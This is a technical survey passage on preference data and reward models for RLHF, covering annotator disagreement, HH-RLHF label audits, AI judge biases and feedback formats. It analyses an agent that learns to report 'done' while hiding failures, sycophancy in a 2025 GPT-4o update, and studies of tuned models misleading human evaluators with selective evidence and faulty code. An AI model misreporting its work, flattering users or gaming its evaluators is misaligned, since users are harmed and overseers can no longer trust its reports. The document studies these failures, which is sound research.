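The policy may also produce candidates whose strengths the evaluator cannot recognise because it doesn't measure them. The spelling checker in the earlier example was harmless in this respect because it gave no reason to prefer either reply. An evaluator does more damage when it rewards one quality at the expense of another.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a proxy that includes only some of the attributes people care about. The proxy is continuous and rises whenever any included attribute rises. The paper proves that if optimisation settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. The proof relies on being able to trade attributes against each other. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could raise the proxy further by reducing that attribute and using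 what this frees up to increase an included one.

For example, suppose a medical answer can have up to 300 words, divided between explanation, warnings and sources. Its true reward is the sum of the square roots of the three word counts, so every part matters, but each extra word in a part adds less than the one before. The policy starts with 50 words of each, for a true reward of 21.2. The evaluator scores only the explanation, and gives longer explanations higher scores. Optimisation first adds the 150 spare words to the explanation, which raises the true reward to 28.3. It then replaces all the warnings and sources with more explanation, which lowers the true reward to 17.3 while the evaluator's score keeps rising.

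Language models don't always meet the theorem's conditions. A policy under a KL penalty normally stops well short of the full optimum, and in this example stopping early would have given a better result than either the start or the end. Some attributes also improve together, as when a clearer explanation exposes an error and the writer fixes it. But where attributes do trade off, the loss can be large. A second theorem in the paper shows that, for any chosen level of utility, optimisation ends below that level if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. In the medical example, leaving out a warning about a dangerous drug interaction could lower utility by far more than the few points in this calculation.

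Adding the missing attributes isn't always enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on this framework and finds conditions under which a proxy can still be catastrophic even though the system's objective includes every attribute that people care about. The medical answer is a milder example. Suppose the evaluator now includes everything that matters and scores warnings and sources correctly, but gives explanation far too much weight, at a full point per word. The answer it scores highest has less than one word each of warnings and sources, and its true reward is about 18.3.

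### Events that the evaluator cannot see

An evaluator may care about the right things and still be unable to observe them. People who judge an AI agent often read its final message without checking every command it ran. In 2024, Lang and colleagues studied evaluators who see only part of what a system did. This problem differs from that of a quality the evaluator never judges, because the policy can influence what the evaluator sees.

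Suppose an agent installing software succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A success is worth 1, a failure that the agent reports is worth 0, and a failure that it hides is worth −1 because the user goes on to rely on broken software. The evaluator receives only a message that says "done" or "failed". It assigns a 95 per cent probability to "done" being true, so it scores "done" 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and "failed" 0.

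| Agent's behaviour | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reports failures | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| Always reports "done" | 0.90 | 0.2 |

Tuning on these scores favours the agent that hides its failures. Correcting the evaluator's beliefs about how often "done" is true doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator learns that the message is true only 60 per cent of the time, it lowers the score to 0.2, the average true reward. An agent that has just failed still earns 0.2 for saying "done" and 0 for admitting the failure. Admitting failure would earn more only if the task failed more than half the time. An evaluator that reads the installation log can give the hidden failure its proper score of −1.

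An evaluator that sees only part of the agent's work can also reward the agent for showing more than the user needs. Suppose the installation succeeds and the agent can attach a long record of its work, which takes time to read and so lowers the user's reward by 0.05. With the record, the evaluator is certain of success and gives a score of 0.95. Without it, an evaluator that trusts "done" 95 per cent of the time gives 0.90. Tuning then favours attaching the record, although this lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.95.

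Developers can find out which kind of gap they face before paying to close it. New labels on the responses the tuned policy now gives most often will expose errors caused by too little data, and more labels on those responses should reduce them. If experts read several hundred samples for a prompt and find no good answer, the policy needs different candidates or a stronger base model. If annotators change their verdicts after seeing an agent's logs, they also need the logs during training, because annotators who see only the final message would favour the same hidden failures however many verdicts they gave.

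## Reliability: random error, shared bias and disagreement

An evaluator that sees everything relevant in a response can still judge it badly. A tired annotator may pick the wrong reply, though a colleague probably wouldn't make the same mistake on the same pair. A whole group may also make the same mistake, for instance by trusting an invented citation because it looks right. Two annotators may also disagree without either being mistaken, because one wants a detailed answer and the other a short one. Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct a shared bias or resolve a difference in preferences.

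Suppose five annotators each label a pair wrongly 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when at least three of them err:

10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

The vote is therefore wrong about 16 per cent of the time, and with 25 annotators the figure falls below 2 per cent. If one pair in ten instead contains an invented citation that fools every annotator, and annotators err independently on 22 per cent of the other pairs, each annotator is still wrong about 30 per cent of the time overall.

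| | Independent errors | One pair in ten fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator wrong | 30% | 30% |
| Majority of 5 wrong | 16% | 17% |
| Majority of 25 wrong | 2% | 10% |
| Two annotators agree | 58% | 69% |

With five labels per pair, the two groups look almost equally good. With 25, the second group still makes every error that its members share, and a larger panel would not bring its error rate below 10 per cent. The second group also agrees more often, although its members are no more accurate, so high agreement is weak evidence that labels are right.

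Differences in taste can produce the same numbers as random error. If 70 per cent of people prefer the detailed answer and 30 per cent the short one, two annotators agree 58 per cent of the time, just as they would if everyone preferred the detailed answer but each independently chose the wrong label 30 per cent of the time. Adding annotators makes it more certain that the majority prefers the detailed answer, but choosing that answer for everyone still gives the minority the one they like less. How much they lose depends on how strongly they feel, which votes do not record. One label per person cannot distinguish taste from error. Asking the same person twice helps, because a stable taste gives the same answer both times and a random slip usually doesn't. Detecting a bias that the whole group shares requires a standard from outside the group.

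### How often people agree

*InstructGPT*'s developers screened and hired about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the training labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group 77.3 per cent. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. If every pair of outputs had one right answer and errors were independent, agreement of 72.6 per cent would mean each labeller was right about 84 per cent of the time. But agreement would be the same with no errors at all if labellers' preferences split 84–16 on every pair.

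Agreement was lower for the crowdworkers who supplied Anthropic's early preference data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed about 63 per cent of the time on average. The researchers had chosen workers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement on labels, and roughly 20 people produced about 80 per cent of the data. Although the workers had been told that lying isn't helpful, they often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, which Bai and colleagues call one of the simplest lies to debunk. This is a shared bias, and collecting more choices from the same workers would have strengthened it.

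Agreement also depends on the task. In *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind two datasets to find out why people disagree. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Both counts leave out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues also sorted samples of the disagreements by cause. Length played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent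 of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in a response in 14 and 24 per cent. They conclude that over 75 per cent of disagreements involve matters such as length, complexity or a prompt with more than one reasonable reading. The causes overlap, so some of those cases may also contain a mistake, but random slips can't be the main explanation.

Reward models tend to hide disagreement among annotators. Skywork-Reward, one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, gave its favoured response an average 84 per cent chance of winning on pairs where annotators agreed, and 76 per cent on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The reward models in the study favoured one response about as strongly where annotators disagreed as where they agreed, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority vote. A policy tuned on such scores therefore learns a preference that only some annotators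 hold about as strongly as one they all share.

People also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who had rated nearly the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset of 0–100 ratings. The ratings differed by 15 points or more on 20 per cent of these pairs. The median annotator's share was 56 per cent, so the annotators with the most repeated pairs were probably much more consistent than the typical one. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that someone in this position has no preference to report and answers only because the form requires a number. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, one annotator gave a request to override a reactor's safety controls a harm rating of 100 in one wording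 and 0 in another.

Ghafouri and colleagues' results undermine the assumption that this inconsistency scatters labels evenly around the truth and so averages out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the gap may come from the scale itself, since an annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also do not yet know whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

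### Label errors in HH-RLHF

The crowdworkers' choices became HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 160,800 training pairs that researchers still use widely. In *Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu, Yi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the better response four times for each of about 76,000 training pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label at least three times out of four on 68 per cent of pairs and disagreed at least that often on 27 per cent. The researchers discarded the remaining 5 per cent, for example because the vote was tied, the two responses were identical or the chosen one was toxic. Later audits using other methods produced a wide range of figures.

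Two of these audits counted how often a reward model trained on the human labels contradicted them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested a publicly available model, which contradicted the labels on 26 per cent of pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) trained its own model and reports 25 per cent. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the labels are noise. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) took a random sample of pairs and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to arbitrate between each one and the similar pair that contradicted it most. Gemini judged the sampled pair's label to be at fault 15 per cent of the time.

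| Audit | What overrules the human label | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4, in at least 3 of 4 votes | 27% |
| Revel and colleagues | Reward model trained on the labels | 26% |
| *RLTHF* | Reward model trained on the labels | 25% |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | Statistical estimate of noise | 39% |
| Song and colleagues | AI arbitrator, shown a contradicting pair | 15% |

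None of these figures measures error against careful human relabelling. Liu and colleagues' published prompt always lists the human-chosen response first, so if GPT-4 tended to pick the first option, the true rate of conflict would be higher than 27 per cent. The verdicts also depend on which model is used. When Song and colleagues audited the HH-RLHF test set with models from three companies, all three agreed on only 48 per cent of the pairs. Gemini had confirmed 191 labelling errors, but the other two models both agreed on only 38 of them. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

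Even so, many of the labels are probably mistakes. Revel and colleagues used a separate AI model to judge which response was more helpful or harmless. It agreed with the human label on 86 per cent of the pairs where a reward model matched that label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34 per cent of the pairs where the reward model contradicted it both times. Two independently trained models thus disagreed with many of the same labels. They might share a bias, but some of the labels found in the audits are hard to defend, such as a preference for a harmful instruction over a safe refusal.

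Correcting labels has brought modest gains so far. Song and colleagues reversed 2,890 labels, deleted 974 pairs and retrained a model with DPO. Its accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.45 to 68.96 per cent, with one run for each version of the data. They changed only about 2 per cent of the training pairs, so the result is weak evidence of what a complete clean-up would do. If most of the remaining errors are random, training already averages many of them out. But averaging works poorly on the hardest pairs. If each annotator is wrong 45 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 25 annotators is still wrong 31 per cent of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that errors are concentrated in these hard pairs.

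### Biases of AI judges

Replacing people with an AI judge removes fatigue and most of the random variation, but it also applies one set of biases to every label. The AI annotators in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 80 per cent for the human annotators. They agreed with the humans roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so they can't have been badly biased on those samples, but their agreement with each other does not show that they were more accurate than people.

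Position bias is the easiest bias to measure, by showing the judge the same two responses in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. When Zheng and colleagues ran this test in 2023, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65 per cent of the time, and an early Claude model did so 24 per cent of the time. A developer who shuffles the order turns this bias into random error, which more labels can reduce.

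Shuffling the answers does not correct a judge's preference for long ones. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues tested this preference on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The same GPT-4 model won 23 per cent of comparisons when told to be concise and 64 per cent when told to be as detailed as possible. Some of that difference may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful. Length is also the most common source of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data, so a judge that favours long answers sometimes reflects the preferences of only some people.

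The same difficulty affects tests of whether judges favour their own writing. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average score of 8 and a rival's 7, while people rate them 7.5 and 7. Only half of the judge's one-point gap is self-preference, because people also rate its answers half a point higher. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the judge's score for its own response. General leniency can look like self-preference on this measure, because a judge that overrates everything by half a point also overrates itself by half a point.

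*Play Favorites* (2025) avoids this by also using each judge's scores for other models' answers. Its statistical model includes the quality of each answer, with one coefficient for the judge's own answers and another for answers by models from the same family. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves higher scores than the quality of their answers justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Llama and Mistral judges showed no bias towards their own families. All these judges are now old, and the results vary too much to support a general rule that AI judges favour models from their own family.

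A newer experiment, *Who Judges Matters* (2026), has judges from several model families score answers from every family, though no judge scores its own answers. It also records the probability the judge assigns to each answer and tests how much of the preference for family members this explains. During tuning, a judge that rewards text it finds predictable could favour a policy that writes like the judge, whichever company built the policy.

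AI judges don't settle human disagreement either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 models on classifying social science texts using a fixed codebook. On the more reliably coded studies, the models agreed with a held-out human about 89 per cent of the time on clear texts but only 66 per cent on texts the human coders disagreed about. The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts.

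### When people approve of the wrong thing

A shared bias reached hundreds of millions of users in April 2025. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI reported on 2 May that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed can favour agreeable answers. It also believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

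A small weight on a new signal can reverse the ranking of two replies. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, and user ratings put the flattering reply 1 point ahead. If the combined reward gives user ratings a weight of w and the main signal 1 − w, the flattering reply gets the higher reward when w exceeds one third.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, where some got the new version and others the old one. But the A/B test measured much the same thing as the new training signal, so it shared the same bias. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery that could have confirmed their impression, and it decided to go ahead because the other results were good. Its explanation of the cause is plausible but rests on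 the company's own word, since the update combined several changes and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the user ratings.

Wen and colleagues tested a similar failure under controlled conditions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They tuned models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could compare approval with correctness. Tuning made people more likely to accept the models' answers but did not make those answers correct more often. The rate at which people accepted incorrect answers rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. The tuned models quoted evidence selectively, argued more coherently for false answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple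 tests people tried.

Later work gives this result mixed support. In 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported bugs that, in their view, made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing them in one experiment, they no longer found evidence for the paper's claim. They did not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The inflated scores in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* came from an AI judge, not people, so the failure is well established for at least one kind of evaluator. The size of the effect Wen and colleagues measured in people needs independent replication.

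### Whether a model can surpass its evaluator

Because judging is easier than writing, a model can become a better writer than the people who judge it. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write the assistant's side of some conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the tuned model's replies to the writers' about 57 per cent of the time. They warn against reading much into this, and the judges came from the same pool of workers that had been fooled by dead web addresses. Even so, the evaluator's own writing skill clearly does not limit how well the policy can write.

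A model can also end up with better judgement than its evaluator. If annotators are wrong 30 per cent of the time, independently, on every pair, a reward model trained on enough of their labels can still rank every pair correctly, because they choose the better response 70 per cent of the time. Annotators do not need to label the same pair twice, because the model combines information from similar pairs. When a fraction q of labels are random errors, estimating people's preference to a given precision takes roughly 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels as it would without errors. That is about six times as many at 30 per cent and a hundred times as many at 45 per cent.

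Some results suggest that this happens in practice. Bai and colleagues' largest preference model had learned only from crowdworkers, yet on about 320 test pairs it agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI judge matched the majority's view of which argument was more persuasive 72 per cent of the time, while a single individual did so 65 per cent of the time. This is a fairer comparison than the 56 per cent agreement between two individuals, because the judge was also measured against the majority.

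Suppose instead that 30 per cent of pairs contain a convincing fake citation, and that annotators get all of those wrong and all the others right. Each annotator is again right 70 per cent of the time. But a reward model that learns perfectly from them will also prefer fake citations, so it too will be right 70 per cent of the time. Whether a model can improve on its evaluator depends on whether it could predict the evaluator's mistakes from the text. If it can, learning the labels well includes learning the mistakes.

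OpenAI tested the limits of this in December 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues used a small model about as capable as GPT-2 to label data, then fine-tuned GPT-4 on the labels, errors included. They measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

recovered share = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80 per cent when the training also rewarded it for confidently disagreeing with its supervisor. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. But on the task closest to preference tuning, predicting which of two ChatGPT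 responses people would prefer, the strong models recovered only about a tenth of the gap, and the quality of the labels mattered most.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved in 2024 when such a gain must occur. Suppose the student picks, from a convex set of functions that includes the true one, the function closest to the supervisor's labels. With errors measured as average squared differences,

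student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels by 0.05, the student's error is at least 0.15. A student that reproduces every label gains nothing. The student improves on its supervisor only because pretraining makes the truth easier for it to represent than the supervisor's mistakes.

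The HH-RLHF audit shows a tuned model resisting bad labels in this way. Song and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on the full dataset and tracked the pairs whose labels the arbitrator had judged wrong. After training, the model favoured the response marked as better on only 41 per cent of those pairs, compared with 71 per cent of clean ones. Although it was trained on the bad labels, it had learned the opposite from the rest of the data. Some of this resistance comes from the test's design, because the same Qwen model had helped to select the suspicious pairs. But the model did learn the labels that the arbitrator cleared, even though those pairs were selected in the same way. A harder objection, which Song and colleagues raise, is that the model and the arbitrator may share preferences that people don't have. The model would then have departed from its human evaluators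 without improving on them.

These results come from models that learn from labels on a fixed set of responses. In most tuning the policy also writes the responses, so training can reinforce those that the evaluator wrongly prefers. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tuned small models with DPO on their own fresh responses and varied the judge. With a weak judge based on the small language model DeBERTa, the tuned models often had win rates above 90 per cent against their starting versions, as scored by that judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by over 10 points in some cases. The losses varied widely between runs, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. With a stronger reward model as judge, win rates were mostly between 50 and 60 per cent and the benchmark losses were smaller.

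## What scalar scores record

Evaluators can report judgements in different forms, and each form leaves something out. A scalar score is one number for one response, such as a mark from 1 to 10. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats a good-or-bad label as a borderline case, a scale with only two marks. A score can carry more information than a choice between two responses, but only if the same mark means the same thing each time an evaluator gives it.

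### Level and distance

Scalar scores record the level of each reply and the distance between replies, while a comparison records only which reply is better. If two replies to the nervous speaker score 2 and 3 out of 10, the scores show that both are bad and that the second is only slightly better. If the second scored 9 instead, the scores would show a large difference, but the comparison would have the same result.

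The distance between rewards affects the tuned policy. In the earlier worked example, the three replies had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the tuned policy gave the warm reply 53 per cent of the time. If that reply's reward were 3 instead of 2, the order of the replies would stay the same, but the policy would give the warm reply 75 per cent of the time.

Only differences between scores affect the tuned policy, but the level of each score still matters because it makes responses comparable even when nobody has judged them side by side. If other replies to the nervous speaker scored 7 or 8, the optimiser should move probability away from both the 2 and the 3. A comparison between those two replies alone would only favour the 3. Developers can also use levels outside the tuning objective, for example to discard training examples that score below a threshold or to find prompts on which every response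 scores badly.

### Offsets and ceilings

Raters who use the scale differently break this connection. Suppose a strict rater would give X a 7 and Y a 6, while a lenient rater would give X a 9 and Y an 8. Both prefer X by one point. If the strict rater sees only X and the lenient one sees only Y, the pooled data contain a 7 for X and an 8 for Y, which reverses the order.

If half the raters are strict and half are lenient, and each response goes to one rater at random, the scores put the two responses in the wrong order a quarter of the time. More scores per response would help, because the averages would approach 8 and 7. They would not help if one team always scored the old model's responses and another the new model's.

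Developers can correct for offsets by subtracting each rater's average. If the strict rater's average is 5 and the lenient rater's is 7, X gets +2 and Y gets +1, which restores the right order. The correction assumes both raters saw responses of similar quality. If the strict rater's average is low because that rater received worse responses, the correction erases a real difference in quality.

Scores can also saturate, because a scale with a maximum can't distinguish between responses that all receive it. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 for responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Human annotators gave a large proportion of the responses a 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a 7 to fewer than 5 per cent. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, point out that this saturation matters most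 when a system must rank its best items correctly, which hard optimisation of a language model also requires.

Suppose the best 10 per cent of a policy's responses all receive 10 out of 10. With accurate scores and no ceiling, best-of-64 sampling would pick a response at about the 98th percentile on average. With the ceiling, about six of the 64 candidates tie at 10 and the choice among them is arbitrary, so the average falls to about the 95th percentile. Drawing 6,400 candidates would not raise it. Averaging over several raters helps only if some of them give the weaker of the tied responses less than 10.

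### Training on numerical scores

A regression reward model learns to predict the score itself. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use the standard loss for this, the squared error. For a response with score s and predicted reward r̂, it is:

loss = (s − r̂(x, y))²

The prediction that minimises this loss is the average score, so a response that half the raters give 1 and half give 7 gets a reward of 4, the same as one that everybody gives 4. The loss also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, although a rater may reserve 10 for something exceptional.

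Rescaling the scores can introduce distances between them that no rater expressed. Bansal and colleagues convert the ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and fit σ(f(x, y)) to them, where f is the model's raw output. If the conversion is linear, ratings of 4, 5 and 6 correspond to raw outputs of 0, 0.69 and 1.61, and a 7 corresponds to an infinitely high one. Tuning a policy on the raw output would therefore reward the step from 5 to 6 a third more than the step from 4 to 5. Their own results were unaffected because they used the model for best-of-64, which depends only on the order of the outputs and so did not use the distances in the original ratings either.

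### Training on good-or-bad labels

Users of a chat product give far more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than careful marks out of ten. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced, trains the policy directly on such labels. Like DPO, it uses an implicit reward, u = λ log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], which measures how far tuning has raised the probability of a response. In the notation used here, the loss that *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out is:

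loss for a good response = w_good · [1 − σ(u − z)]

loss for a bad response = w_bad · [1 − σ(z − u)]

The reference point z is λ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average of u over the policy's own responses. The loss falls when u is above z for a good response or below z for a bad one. The idea of a reference point comes from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and the weights w_good and w_bad let developers treat the two labels differently.

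KTO assumes that good responses belong above a single reference point and bad ones below it, and its labels don't record how far. Ethayarajh and colleagues still found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. This was true even when they made the KTO labels by splitting DPO's preference pairs, so that each loser counted as bad however narrowly it had lost. But *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, KTO improved win rate only about half as much as DPO did.

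Jung and colleagues propose binary classifier optimisation (BCO), which treats the task as ordinary classification:

loss for a good response = −log σ(u − δ)

loss for a bad response = −log σ(δ − u)

The threshold δ lies halfway between the average u of the good responses and that of the bad ones. Jung and colleagues prove that BCO's losses on a good and a bad response to the same prompt always add up to more than DPO's loss on that pair. Reducing BCO's loss therefore lowers an upper limit on DPO's loss. The threshold affects how tight this limit is. If the good response has a u of 5 and the bad one has a u of 3, DPO's loss is 0.13. BCO's loss is 0.63 with the threshold at 4, but 3.06 with the threshold at 0, because the bad response then counts as a serious mistake even though the policy already ranks the pair correctly.

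When a label contradicts the policy, BCO makes a large update and KTO makes almost none. If a response marked good lies 5 points below the threshold, the slope of the loss, which determines the size of the update, is 0.99 in BCO and 0.007 in KTO with a weight of 1. KTO's small update protects the policy from labelling errors, but it also makes the policy slow to correct its worst mistakes.

BCO's proof also assumes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels come from the same mix of prompts. A model that writes well and codes badly will get thumbs-up mostly on writing and thumbs-down mostly on code, so a classifier could learn to distinguish writing from code instead of good responses from bad ones. BCO therefore multiplies the loss for each thumbs-down by the estimated odds that a response to the same prompt would get a thumbs-up. On a coding prompt where 20 per cent of labels are thumbs-up,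 a thumbs-down gets a weight of 20/80, or 0.25.

For some of their experiments, Jung and colleagues labeled a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, so a 4 and a 1 got the same label. A threshold can also help interpret finer scales. Fageot and colleagues' statistical model treats every rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary one at a neutral level, which the model learns from the data. But all raters share that neutral level, so the model has no separate term for how strict or lenient each rater is.

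### Several qualities in one number

People usually want several qualities at once, and a single score has to combine them. Suppose three replies have these values for helpfulness and safety:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 0.1 + 0.8w for A, 0.9 − 0.8w for B and 0.45 for C. The sums for A and B add up to 1, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or more, and C can't win for any w. Yet someone who wants a reply that is passable on both qualities would pick C. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both qualities, which looks better than C, but every user gets a reply that fails badly on one of them.

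This problem comes from adding the ratings, but a single score doesn't have to be a sum. If each reply's score is the lower of its two ratings, C wins with 0.45 against 0.1 for the others. An annotator who gives one overall mark may judge similarly. But developers can't tell from that mark which quality lowered it, and they can't recover the safety ratings if they later decide that safety matters more. Song links single scores to the "alignment tax", in which tuning improves the qualities that are easiest to optimise and makes others worse.

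Many developers therefore collect or model the qualities separately. Jiang and colleagues describe systems that use one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and one that uses three, for relevance, factuality and completeness. In the SteerLM method, a model predicts scores for several attributes of a response. Song groups SteerLM with the HelpSteer datasets as work on specifying which quality the policy should emphasise. With this approach, developers don't have to fix a single trade-off during training.

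In a survey, Jiang and colleagues say that separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness effectively eased the trade-off between the two. But such systems often change the tuning method as well as the scores. Safe RLHF, for example, maximises helpfulness while limiting a separate safety cost. It enforces the limit with the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight on safety during training.

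Developers who keep the scores separate must still decide how to combine them. Suppose they maximise helpfulness and require a safety score of at least 0.4. If every reply must meet the limit, the best policy always gives C, which has a helpfulness of 0.45. If only the average must meet it, a mixture of 62.5 per cent A and 37.5 per cent B raises average helpfulness to 0.6, but most of its replies have a safety score of 0.1.

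### The same responses, scored and compared

If scores and comparisons measured the same preference, the response with the higher score would normally win a direct comparison. Bansal and colleagues tested this by collecting ratings from 1 to 7 and, independently, comparisons of the same responses with ties allowed. They then checked whether the ratings and comparisons agreed on each pair.

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) | Humans (500 pairs) |
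|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format only | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 8.9% | 14.2% |

The paper's main finding is that the formats disagree about 60 per cent of the time, but most of these disagreements are between a tie and a preference. Position bias also caused some of GPT-3.5-Turbo's ties, because Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the responses. The agreement was still weak, since two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same overall shares of ties and wins would have matched on 38 per cent of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 33 per cent for humans.

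For humans, switching between ratings and comparisons may matter little more than switching annotators. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement on comparisons, a fourth annotator matched the majority of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, with half credit if only one side chose a tie. Scored the same way, the human ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1 per cent of the time. The figures aren't exactly comparable, since the first involves a majority vote, but they suggest that much of the apparent conflict between formats is ordinary disagreement among annotators. In at least one case, though, the format did seem to change what people valued. Annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated it marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

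Bansal and colleagues also trained a reward model on each kind of GPT-3.5-Turbo label and used it to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. Human judges compared the chosen responses with those from an older OpenAI model. Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9 per cent to 39.2 with the reward model trained on ratings and to 45.1 with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 5 points with the ratings model and 4.3 with the comparisons model, so the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. Bansal and colleagues argue that each test format favours the model trained on the same format, but a lead of 0.7 points on 553 instructions is too small to support that for ratings.

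In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied how an AI judge's response to style depends on whether it compares two responses or scores each one separately. They took pairs of responses from a public benchmark and rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The judges were four open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The rewritten response became the winner in about 35 per cent of cases when the judges compared the two, and in 9 per cent when they scored each one separately.

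The benchmark has no right answers, so some of the rewritten responses may actually have been better. Tripathi and colleagues therefore built a second test from prompts with three formatting instructions, which code can check. When both responses followed every instruction and only one had the altered style, the judges gave them equal scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons. Equal scores alone are weak evidence, because a judge that gave every response a 5 would also produce them. Pairs in which one response had an assertive tone but broke some of the instructions provide stronger evidence. The two largest judges became much less accurate when they compared these responses directly, especially if the assertive one broke only one or two instructions, but their accuracy when scoring remained stable.

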